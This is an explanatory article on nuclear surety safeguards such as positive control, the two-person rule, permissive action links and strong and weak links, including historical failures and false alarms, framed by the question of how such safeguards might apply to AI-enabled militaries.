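# Positive control and two-person rules as safeguards for AI-run militaries

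## What are positive control and the two-person rule, and why were they adopted?

Positive control and the two-person rule are safeguards on the use of nuclear weapons. Positive control makes a weapon or force available to the proper authority when that authority orders its use, and to nobody at any other time. The two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for any critical act, such as working on a warhead or turning a launch key, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. The United States developed both during the Cold War, and nearly every other nuclear-armed state claims to have some version of the two-person rule. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for intelligence, planning and weapons, and some proposals would extend the nuclear safeguards to conventional forces that depend on AI. How well the safeguards would work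 there depends largely on what their designers meant them to prevent.

### Nuclear surety

Keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control is known in the US as "nuclear surety". The US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term, according to a footnote in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters. Usually, safety covers accidents and faults, security covers theft, sabotage and intruders, and control covers who can direct and fire the weapons.

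The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that took effect on December 17, 2024. It sets four standards, which in plain words come to this:

- A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
- Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon except on a war order or at the direction of competent authority.
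- No weapon may arm, launch or release by mistake, either in ordinary handling or in a credible emergency such as a crash or a fire.
- Nobody may get at a weapon or interfere with it, physically or digitally, in a way that could lead to its loss or unauthorized use.

The mention of digital means is new. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) has the older wording, which required only "adequate security". Pentagon official Deborah Rosenblum announced the change in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* and said the standards had not substantively changed since 1960.

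In these rules, the Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen. The standard for accidents is that, in normal conditions and before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For deliberate misuse, the Department of Defense handbook describes layers of locks, guards and personnel screening but gives no comparable figure.

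The 2024 definition of surety also counts any loss of a weapon's effectiveness as a failure, so a bomb that nobody could set off would not meet it, even though it would be very safe.

### What the two terms cover

Not all writers on nuclear forces use "positive control" in the two-sided sense given above. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, uses it only for the assurance that weapons will work whenever the authority wants them, and calls the prevention of all other use "negative control". The two-sided sense is close to the Pentagon's term "use control", which means measures that allow authorized use and prevent or delay any other use.

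The term "positive control" also has unrelated military uses. In airspace management, controllers exercise positive control when they identify, track and direct each aircraft electronically, instead of relying on agreed routes and altitudes. Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force in the Cold War, used the term for launching bombers on warning without committing them to attack. The crews flew to a set point and turned for home unless they received a coded order to go on, so a crew whose radio failed would not attack.

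The two-person rule is narrower. In the handbook's version, at least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must have passed a reliability screening and know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act. The 2024 instruction also bars people with access to "Sigma 14" information, which covers ways of bypassing a weapon's protections, from serving on a two-person team that could gain access to a weapon. The instruction gives no reason, but presumably such a person could do something wrong that a partner would not recognize.

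In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared the nine nuclear-armed states and found that all claim to require two people at some point, except North Korea, for which little information is available. In some countries, two people must make simultaneous movements or each hold half of a code. In others, a separate official verifies the order and reports through a separate chain of command, or one chain of command handles the launchers and another the warheads.

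Lewis and Tertrais also distinguish authority, the legal right to order nuclear use, from ability, the physical means of carrying it out. The two-person rule divides the ability between two people but need not divide the authority. In the United States, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and no second person has to agree.

### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the underlying problem its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used by accident or without authorization. Many measures that help with one demand make the other harder to meet. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter comparing nuclear with cyber operations, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, for much stricter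 civilian control than for conventional arms, and call the result a trilemma.

States can favor assertive or delegative control. Under assertive control, leaders keep the authority to fire, and often the physical means, at the center. This guards against a rogue officer, but an enemy who destroys the center may leave the whole force unable to fire. Under delegative control, leaders pass authority down to commanders in the field, who can then fire even if the capital is destroyed, but can also fire when they should not. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) notes that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds, which can raise the risk of unauthorized or inadvertent use.

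Instructions issued under a presidential authorization of May 1957 allowed the US armed forces to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances when there was no time for a specific decision by the president. According to Feaver and Geers, as many as seven senior commanders held some authority of this kind between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. A commander could not use this authority if the code for a weapon's lock stayed in Washington, so he needs everything required to issue a valid launch order. Feaver and Geers point out that he can therefore also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him.

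A lock can also prevent authorized use. Suppose an American custodian at a base in Europe holds a bomb with a combination lock, and only a distant headquarters has the combination. War begins and the president orders the bomb's use, but a strike destroys the headquarters before the order reaches the base by radio. The order is lawful and genuine, but the custodian can't carry it out without the combination.

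General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised almost exactly this case in September 1962, at a secret hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the congressional body that oversaw nuclear weapons. He did not want American forces to find their weapons inoperative because a headquarters was gone or communications had failed. The worry was plausible, since the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

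One remedy was to give the custodian the combination in advance, which restored readiness but defeated most of the lock's purpose.

### From allied bases to coded locks

The locks came out of a dispute over the custody of American nuclear weapons abroad. During the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons on the territory of its NATO allies, many of them for delivery by allied aircraft and missiles. The law required the weapons to stay in American custody. In late 1960 a group from the Joint Committee, led by Holifield, visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from the United Kingdom to Turkey, to check whether this requirement was being met.

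They came back alarmed, and Holifield wrote to President Kennedy on February 15, 1961, warning of unauthorized use and accidental detonation under a "fictional" system of custody (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). At the 1962 hearing he said that the United States had, for all practical purposes, turned custody over to friendly nations. He worried about sabotage, espionage, or a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with a shaky government. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic lock with the master control in American hands.

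During the Berlin crisis later in 1961, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum for Kennedy, described this "permissive link" as a combination lock whose combination custodians would receive only when someone authorized firing. It also reported a military task force's fear that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use, because NATO's command posts and communications were too exposed. The memorandum thus covered both sides of Feaver's dilemma before it had that name.

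On June 6, 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). This was the broadest of five options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The narrowest would have covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. The devices soon became known as permissive action links, or PALs, and in March 1963 their development was given the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

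Holifield had helped start the policy, but he thought it was going too far. He wanted locks where allies or intruders might seize a weapon, but thought they would only cause obstruction and delay on American ships, where the weapons were entirely under American control. Lemnitzer agreed, and warned the committee that a device rushed into service could effectively disarm the forces it was supposed to protect.

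In advice attached to the White House order, Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock: stopping a single deranged individual, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat, and making a stolen weapon useless. He expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against the deranged individual and to deter unauthorized use by troops. He thought it could not fully protect a stolen weapon unless designers found a way to make the weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

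All four aims concern people who might use a weapon without permission, not a president who gives permission because somebody has told him something false. That omission was reasonable in a memorandum about locks, but it limits what anyone can expect from a similar device in an AI-enabled force.

### Where AI enters the chain of command

AI can do four kinds of work in a military. It can produce information, for instance by finding missile launchers in satellite images or combining sensor reports into a warning. It can plan, by proposing targets or comparing courses of action. It can relay orders, either by routing messages or by turning a commander's broad instruction into detailed tasks for many units. And it can operate weapons. In an AI-enabled force, AI does some or all of this work while people still hold command. In an AI-run military, AI systems fill most of the posts between the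 top commander and the weapons. It is unclear how a rule requiring two people at a post would apply to posts where no people work.

Public commitments have focused on the final decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must not replace human judgment in authorizing nuclear use. Shanahan (2025) is a retired US Air Force general who ran Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to apply AI to surveillance imagery. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he welcomes the agreement but thinks it deals with the easier part of the problem. He is more worried about intelligence tools, conventional weapon systems and planning software that are outside the nuclear system but feed into it. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive from these systems.

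Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures, but he considered it all but certain that AI would enter them indirectly. By March 2026, Hayes was describing the modernization of US nuclear communications as a move toward AI-enabled systems, and he complained that the testing rules he had obtained included no measure of how reliable the algorithms were.

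### Three questions about an order

Anyone who receives an order to use force could ask whether it is genuine, whether it is based on true information, and whether to obey it. Nuclear procedures mainly check whether the order is genuine. Authentication checks that an order comes from the stated authority and that nobody has altered it or replayed an old one, but it does not show that the order is wise.

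An order can pass that check and still rest on a mistake. Warning systems have wrongly reported incoming missiles. If a president believed such a report and ordered a strike, the codes would match, the locks would open, and each officer at the launch panel would see the other doing everything correctly. Conversely, an officer who sees a real attack but has no authority to respond might forge an order based on accurate information.

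An order may be authentic and well informed but still unlawful or reckless, so whether to obey it is a separate question. According to Hayes, US Strategic Command's testing rules measure the probability that crews will receive a valid message and take every action needed to commit a weapon. The rules do not address whether crews should obey, and a crew that stopped to ask for reasons would presumably count as a failure. Some crews might still ask. Lewis and Tertrais cite reports that American submarine captains are expected to make contact if a launch order arrives unexpectedly, and at least one captain has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification in peacetime. But Lewis and Tertrais think even a completely irrational order might be carried out during a crisis.

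## How do nuclear safeguards work, from the release order to the warhead?

A release order is the message that authorizes a force to use a weapon. In the United States, it starts with the president. For a land-based missile, it then passes through a command center and at least two launch crews before reaching a warhead. Many details are secret, but official documents, museums and independent researchers provide enough information to trace an order's path to a Minuteman III, the American intercontinental missile.

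### The president's code and the command center

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase called the "football". It holds secure communication equipment and a book of preplanned strike options, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). The president, who has sole authority to order nuclear use, can choose one of these options, ask planners for a new one, or wait. To order a strike, the president contacts a command center, most likely the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

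The officers there must first establish who is calling. The president proves his or her identity with a plastic card called the "biscuit", which reportedly carries a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates each day. The code only shows that the caller is the president. It can't unlock or launch anything, though people often call it "the nuclear codes". The card can also go missing. After the 1981 attempt on Ronald Reagan's life, the FBI found his card with his clothes in a hospital trash can.

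Once the officers are satisfied, they turn the order into an emergency action message, the coded message sent to the forces. Knight-Boyle puts its length at only about 150 characters. It contains the chosen strike plan, the time to launch, authentication codes, and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads, but not the president's reasons for giving the order. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control, as saying the war room would need "a minute or so" to carry out its part.

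Other posts can send the message if an attack destroys the Pentagon. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the Global Operations Center in Omaha and two types of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B. They write that one E-4B is always in the air, while Knight-Boyle writes that one is always ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B can also launch Minuteman missiles itself if the underground launch centers are out of action. Each extra post makes a genuine order more likely to get through, but it also adds a place from which somebody could try to send a false one. The crews who receive a message therefore need a way to check it without knowing or trusting the sender.

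### How a Minuteman crew checks the order

Two officers staff each underground launch control center. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a former Minuteman launch center. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the speaker. The officers verify it and unlock a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel. They then strap into their chairs and begin the countdown. The commander calls out the code letters one at a time, and the deputy checks and repeats each one.

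The safe has two combination locks, one for each officer, so neither can open it alone. According to Google Arts & Culture, which shows a safe donated by a missile commander, it held the launch keys and several sealed authenticators, each a card with a code inside a sealed cover. The officers select a particular card and compare its code with the one in the message. The card stays sealed until then, so a crew member can't learn the code beforehand and forge a matching order.

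Published accounts differ on whether the crew verifies the message before or after opening the safe. The National Park Service and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* put verification first. Knight-Boyle has the crew open the safe first, to get the card they use to verify the message. The description on Google Arts & Culture would reconcile these accounts. It suggests that the officers check the message twice, first agreeing that it is authentic and then opening the safe to compare it with the sealed card.

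The mathematics behind such codes is easier to see in a small example from *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a textbook on security. Suppose a commander can send one of two orders, to strike target A or target B, as a number between 000 and 999. The commander and the recipient share a secret key with two parts:

- Even numbers mean A and odd numbers mean B.
- A genuine number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337.

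Only 12, 349 and 686 pass the test. An enemy who knows the method but not the key has about one chance in 337 of sending a number that the recipient will accept. More computing power would not help, because the enemy has no information from which to calculate the key. But an enemy who intercepts a genuine 12, which means A, can add 337 and send 349, which the recipient will accept as an order to strike B. A practical code must therefore resist alteration as well as guessing, and its users must never use a key twice. Digital signatures also guard against both, and neither method depends on recognizing a commander's voice, which software can now imitate.

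The requirement for an authentic order applies in war as well as in peace. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (2020), a commander may depart from a particular safety rule in an emergency but may not use a nuclear weapon until an authentic execution order arrives.

### Keys and votes

Each officer inserts a launch key into a console. The two key switches at Delta One were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both at once. In the current system, each crew has to turn a key and three "cooperative launch switches" simultaneously, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about the missile force.

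A successful key turn sends what the Air Force calls a launch vote. The Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* explains that a crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron and two different votes enable a launch. The second vote normally comes from another launch center but can also come from an airborne command post.

A squadron has 50 missiles and five two-person crews. Each crew has one vote, and a launch takes two. One crew can't start or stop a launch alone. Wiese presents both limits as advantages, since other crews can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. Knight-Boyle points out that a launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. This assumes the six make up three whole crews. If four officers in four different launch centers refused, only one crew could still vote, and the launch would need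 a second vote from the air.

Requiring more votes makes an unauthorized launch harder, but it also makes an ordered launch easier to block. If the missiles needed all five votes, one reluctant officer or one bomb on a launch center could stop the squadron from firing. If they needed only one vote, two officers in one room could start a nuclear war, provided they had the launch code.

Minuteman crews also can't launch without a code that comes from outside, so two crews who conspired would still need to obtain it. Blair claimed that the Air Force kept this code at eight zeros until 1977, but the Air Force denies it. Wiese quotes an officer who compares the enabling step to cocking a pistol and the launch vote to pulling the trigger.

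The missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall or disarm them in flight. Submarines take about 15 minutes. On each submarine, the captain and executive officer open a safe to get a "fire-control" key, and a launch reportedly requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

Some of the protection comes from old equipment. Officers told Wiese that the missile complex was mostly "off the grid" and that most modern computers could not communicate with it. One called this "protection through antiquity". This protection may not last. Cortino and Murphy describe a move toward internet-like networks in nuclear communications, and Knight-Boyle expects modernization to make the system more vulnerable to cyberattack.

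### What the two-person rule requires

Members of a two-person team must pass the screening and be able to spot a wrong act. The U.S. Air Force (2020), in an instruction on nuclear surety, also requires them to have a commander's authorization, a supervisor's verification and completed surety training. Each member must be assigned to that particular task, so an otherwise qualified airman who happens to be nearby does not count.

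If one member of a two-person team begins a wrong procedure, the other must immediately act to stop it and report it to a supervisor. Military personnel who ignore these duties violate military law.

The two-person rule applies in marked areas called "no-lone zones". Airmen must report a violation whenever a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or critical component, even with no sign that the person touched anything. But briefly losing sight of a partner is not a violation if the partner had no such opportunity. If a qualified pair is present, a third person may use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved, as long as the lavatory gives no access to the weapon.

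Other rules address ways a pair might be weaker than it looks. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls entry to the zone can't be the partner of someone inside. A visitor who doesn't qualify needs two escorts who understand the visitor's work well enough to notice if something is wrong. During some maintenance at launch centers, airmen secure an entrance with two padlocks and divide the combinations so that nobody knows both.

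These rules work best when a written procedure specifies the correct action. A technician can see that a partner has skipped a step because both know the procedure. Launch officers have no such procedure for checking whether an attack is under way. Knight-Boyle writes that officers in underground bunkers would have effectively no context for a launch order, and so no basis for judging whether it was lawful.

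The Air Force instruction also provides for single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, though it bars pilots with interim certification from flying them. Once such an aircraft is in the air, nobody else is aboard to watch the pilot, and a coded lock is the main remaining barrier to unauthorized use.

### Permissive action links

Entering the right code in a permissive action link (PAL) unlocks the weapon but does not set it off. The code enables the weapon's "prearming" circuits, according to the Department of Defense (DoD)'s *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual. *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) defines prearming as configuring a weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will start the sequence that leads to a nuclear detonation.

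*Nuclear Command and Control* sums up the American approach as "authorization, environment, intent". A warhead should detonate only if the president or a lawful successor has authorized its use, the weapon has sensed the conditions of its delivery, and the officer in command has deliberately ordered it to work. An artillery shell, for example, must sense the enormous acceleration of being fired from a gun. The PAL code provides authorization, and a separate arming code or pair of launch keys signals intent.

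In the 1996 manual, PALs are only one of several coded systems. Bombs and cruise missiles on strategic bombers have a "Code Enable System", and intercontinental missiles have a "Positive Enable System", which requires a code before launch. The code that enables a Minuteman is therefore not a PAL code in the manual's terms, although it does a similar job. Many writers use "PAL" for all of these systems.

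Early PALs had four-digit codes, and later ones had six and then twelve digits. A thief who could try one four-digit code every second would get through all 10,000 in less than three hours, so designers also limited the number of attempts. The actual limits are not public, but if a lock allowed only ten tries, a thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 1,000 with four digits, one in 100,000 with six, and one in 100 billion with twelve. After too many wrong codes, some later models disable the weapon, which then has to go back to a factory.

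Managing the codes was harder than making the locks. The United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons assigned to NATO when Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962. Planners first thought of a universal unlock message, but as strategy changed, presidents also wanted to be able to release a selected group, such as the nuclear artillery in Germany, while everything else stayed locked. Technicians also needed codes to open weapons for maintenance, but a technician who unlocked one bomb to change its battery must not be able to work out the code for all the others. The solution was a one-way calculation that lets someone with the master code derive the code for a single weapon but prevents anyone from working backward to the master. Later locks also allow crews to change codes in the field, so that they can lock weapons again after a false alarm.

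A thief might ignore the code and try to take the weapon apart. The Department of Defense's handbook lists two defenses. An active protection system uses sensors to detect an attempt to reach critical components, then automatically damages or destroys those components. A command disablement system also makes the warhead inoperable, but a person has to start it, for instance when an enemy is about to capture a base. Neither system is on every weapon.

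The designers wanted the weapon to be impossible to detonate without the code, even for someone who had the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports, for example, that control devices on airborne command posts have a protective charge that destroys them. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimeter across could survive the blast, so programmers rewrote the software to split each key into two parts and store them more than a millimeter apart.

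The manual describes these features as ways to "delay" unauthorized use, a more modest claim than preventing it. This relies on guards arriving before a thief succeeds. A PAL also does not stop someone who has received the right code.

### Strong links and weak links

An accident could send stray electricity to a weapon's firing circuits even if nobody is trying to use the weapon. For example, an aircraft carrying a bomb might crash and burn, or lightning might strike a warhead during transport.

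To prevent accidental detonation, designers enclose the parts essential for detonation in a barrier that blocks electrical energy. The signals needed to fire the weapon can enter only through gateways called strong links. A strong link opens when it receives one particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and any other pattern makes it lock in the safe position. Engineers choose patterns that lightning or static electricity is extremely unlikely to produce by chance.

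Modern American weapons have two strong links with different patterns. One opens on a signal of human intent, which the Department of Defense requires a person to enter and does not allow the weapon to store. But the switch reacts only to the pattern of pulses, so the surrounding procedures have to ensure that a person supplied it. The other strong link opens when sensors show that the weapon is following its expected path. For a ballistic missile, this means leaving the atmosphere and reentering it.

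A very hot fire could eventually melt the barrier and damage the strong links, so the weapon also has weak links. These are components that the weapon needs in order to detonate but that fail under less heat or force than the strong links can withstand. Ideally they sit right beside the strong links, so that both are exposed to the same fire. The weak link then fails first, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

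The chance of a premature nuclear detonation must be at most one in a million for each credible accident. If the conventional explosive inside the warhead goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also be at most one in a million.

Using two strong links helps only if they fail independently. Suppose each had a one in a thousand chance of opening wrongly in a certain kind of accident. If the failures were independent, the chance of both opening would be one in a million. If every fault that opened one also opened the other, the chance would still be one in a thousand, and the second link would add nothing. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when one fault defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. Giving the links different signal patterns reduces this risk, because a signal that happens to match one link will not open the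 other.

### Screening the approvers

Keys, codes and two-person rules all depend on the reliability of the people who use them. The Departments of Defense and Energy therefore run reliability programs for everyone who handles nuclear weapons or has access to them. Before someone takes up a post, officials conduct a security investigation and a medical evaluation, read the person's file and confirm professional qualifications. They also interview candidates, who can disclose anything that might affect the decision. A certifying official then decides whether the person is reliable enough. Evaluations continue throughout the assignment, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses the job.

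Screening protects the two-person rule in particular. A partner may stop one unreliable person, but may be of little use if both are unreliable or if one can pressure the other.

Wiese writes that the program is meant to remove both people who would be more likely to launch without an order from the president and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The second purpose follows from the always side of the dilemma, since an enemy who expected crews to refuse might not be deterred. But it also means the Air Force selects its approvers partly for their willingness to approve. It is hard to see how an evaluator could reliably tell an officer who would hesitate over any launch from one who would hesitate only over a suspicious one.

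### How other arrangements balance always and never

American bombs for NATO allies add another authority to the chain. Under the 1996 manual, NATO commanders authorize the allied unit's mission, while US commanders authorize American custodians to hand over and release the weapon. The custodians need a valid order through both channels, an arrangement called a dual key. This makes it harder for either side to use the bomb alone, but a break in either channel could also stop an authorized strike.

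Britain's arrangements for its missile submarines put more weight on being able to fire than on preventing misuse. *Nuclear Command and Control* says that the British government worried about a submarine whose crew could not arm its missiles because an attack had killed everyone with authority to send the code. Britain therefore keeps the arming material on board, in safes under the officers' control, with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire. This means the submarine can still fire if the capital is destroyed, but preventing misuse depends mainly on the officers.

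A method called secret sharing offers something in between. Cryptographers Blakley and Shamir invented it independently in 1979, when American officials feared that a Soviet strike on the leadership would leave the arsenal intact but useless. Suppose a government wants any two ministers to be able to release a weapon if the prime minister dies. It represents the unlock code as a point on a vertical axis, draws a random line through that point, and gives each minister a different point on the line. One point is useless alone, because lines through it can meet the axis anywhere, but any two ministers can combine their points to draw the line and read the code where it crosses the axis. To require three generals instead, the government can use a plane, since three points determine a plane. The government can choose how many people must agree and how many can die before the code is lost.

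In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff are each believed to have a briefcase linked to the command network, and the General Staff passes the order and codes to the forces. It is unclear from public accounts whether the president can order a launch alone. The Soviet Union also built a backup called Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West. Former Soviet officers have said the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff was lost, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch command rockets. These would broadcast launch orders to the rest of the force as they flew. By this account, people still made the final decision, though they would have relied on the sensors for almost all their information.

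According to Cortino and Murphy, the United States developed a similar rocket system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, in 1961 to broadcast launch codes when leaders could not send orders in other ways.

Soviet codes also showed how strongly safeguards can prevent unauthorized use. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not use the weapons, because Moscow controlled the codes and the command system.

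Pakistan's case shows that a state also has to trust whoever makes its locks. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping to protect Pakistan's arsenal, but the money went to training and to equipment such as helicopters and night-vision devices. American officials decided they could not legally supply PALs, and Pakistani officials feared an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch". US officials believe Pakistan has since developed its own version of PALs.

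### Where the information is checked

The United States checks the information behind a possible launch order in its warning system, before the president decides. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars later track the missile in flight. The two rely on different physical principles, so a fault in one is less likely to appear in the other. Knight-Boyle estimates that the radars could identify a missile about ten minutes after launch. The president might have less than ten minutes to decide and could order a strike before the radars had confirmed anything.

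None of the safeguards that come after the president's decision repeats this check.

| Safeguard | Threat it meets | What it leaves open | Tests the information behind the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's identity code | An impostor who calls the command center | A real president who is mistaken or misinformed | No |
| Message codes and sealed authenticators | A forged or altered order | A genuine order given for a bad reason | No |
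| Safe with two locks | One officer who tries to take the keys or authenticators | Two officers who act together | No |
| Launch keys 12 feet apart | One officer who tries to turn both keys | A crew that correctly follows a mistaken order | No |
| Votes from two crews | One crew that tries to start or block a launch | Several crews that act on the same mistaken order | No |
| Two-person rule | Error or sabotage by a lone person | Collusion, or an error that neither partner recognizes | No |
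| PAL or other coded lock | Use by someone without the code | Use by anyone who receives or steals the code | No |
| Attempt limits and tamper responses | Guessing the code or dismantling a stolen weapon | Use with the correct code | No |
| Strong and weak links | Fire, lightning, a crash or stray electricity | Deliberate use with the correct signals | No |
| Reliability screening | Unstable, disloyal or unqualified personnel | Reliable people who carry out a mistaken order | No |
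| Separate NATO and US channels | Use by one authority without the other | Two authorities that believe the same false report | No |

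## How well have the nuclear safeguards worked?

As far as the public knows, no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or without authorization, but the safeguards have failed many times. In some cases, people lost track of weapons, left codes where crews could use them, or broke the rules for launch officers. In others, people followed procedure but a warning system falsely indicated an attack.

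### Locks, weapons and crews

Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons assigned to NATO, and coded locks (PALs) spread slowly through the rest of the arsenal. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and the armed forces needed about two more years to install them. In 1981 about half of all American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks. The blog Commonplace Facts (2020) quotes the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, who says that Strategic Air Command in particular resisted technical safeguards because they might make the weapons harder to use.

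The all-zero code is the best-known example. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted but had set them all to 00000000. The launch checklist required crews to make sure nobody had dialed in any digit other than zero. When Blair told McNamara decades later, McNamara said he was shocked and outraged.

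When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The Air Force also pointed out that an enabled missile would still need launch commands from two separate launch centers.

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. A 1973 technical manual specified that the code switches be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had a crew member turn a switch, with no step for entering a different code. By 1978, after new panels had arrived, the checklist included a step for inserting an unlock code. According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command needed to remove the enable code from the launch centers, so the code must have been there before.

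The two sides may be using the word "code" differently. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to another panel, so the zeros may have been a dial setting rather than the signal sent to the missile. The Air Force's denial could then be literally true, but Blair would still be right on the main point, that until 1977 crews already had what they needed to unlock their missiles. The lock was therefore no barrier to the crews themselves, and the remaining safeguards against them were the two-person key turn and the vote from a second launch center.

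The safeguards were weaker than they looked, because crews often slept on duty in violation of the two-person rule. Blair writes that the Air Force wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would then be on alert more often, so it decided to let officers nap during their shifts. It installed a new lock to make up for having only one person awake.

Blair also quotes a 1962 crew manual about a fault that left a missile one more error away from starting its countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, he says, the only remedy was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open.

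Custody of the weapons failed in 2007. On August 29, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, not knowing that six carried nuclear warheads. The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where several more hours passed before anyone noticed the warheads. Nobody accounted for them for about 36 hours.

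Several groups should have caught the mistake, including the crew that took the missiles out of storage and the bomber's crew, but they skipped some or all of their checks. One member of the aircrew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the ones without nuclear warheads. Having many people present did not help, because they all shared the same false belief about the missiles. The warheads' internal protections stayed in place, and nobody had sent the codes or signals needed to arm them. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) mentions another custody failure, in 2006, when the military sent Minuteman nose-cone assemblies to Taiwan by mistake.

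In 2014, while investigating drug use, the Air Force discovered that 34 launch officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. It eventually decertified 92 officers. The two-person rule depends on partners reporting each other's violations, but the cheating had spread widely before the drug investigation uncovered it. Cheating on an exam is far less serious than conspiring to launch a missile, and the officers still lacked the outside code they would have needed.

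Less serious failures are common. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving its nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from faulty equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules. The total is a poor measure of danger without a count of the serious incidents, and a long list may partly reflect diligent reporting.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

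Warning officers dealt with ambiguous signals every day. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences among the main command posts between January 1979 and June 1980. Another 147 conferences concerned possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the next level, a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers. The highest-level conference, which brings in the president, had never been held.

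One of the four came on November 9, 1979, when screens at the main command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from the computers of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

The satellites and radars exposed the error. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, and both were working normally. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). He wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute and that the conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November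 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. The officers could check so quickly because some sensors sent data straight to them as well as to NORAD.

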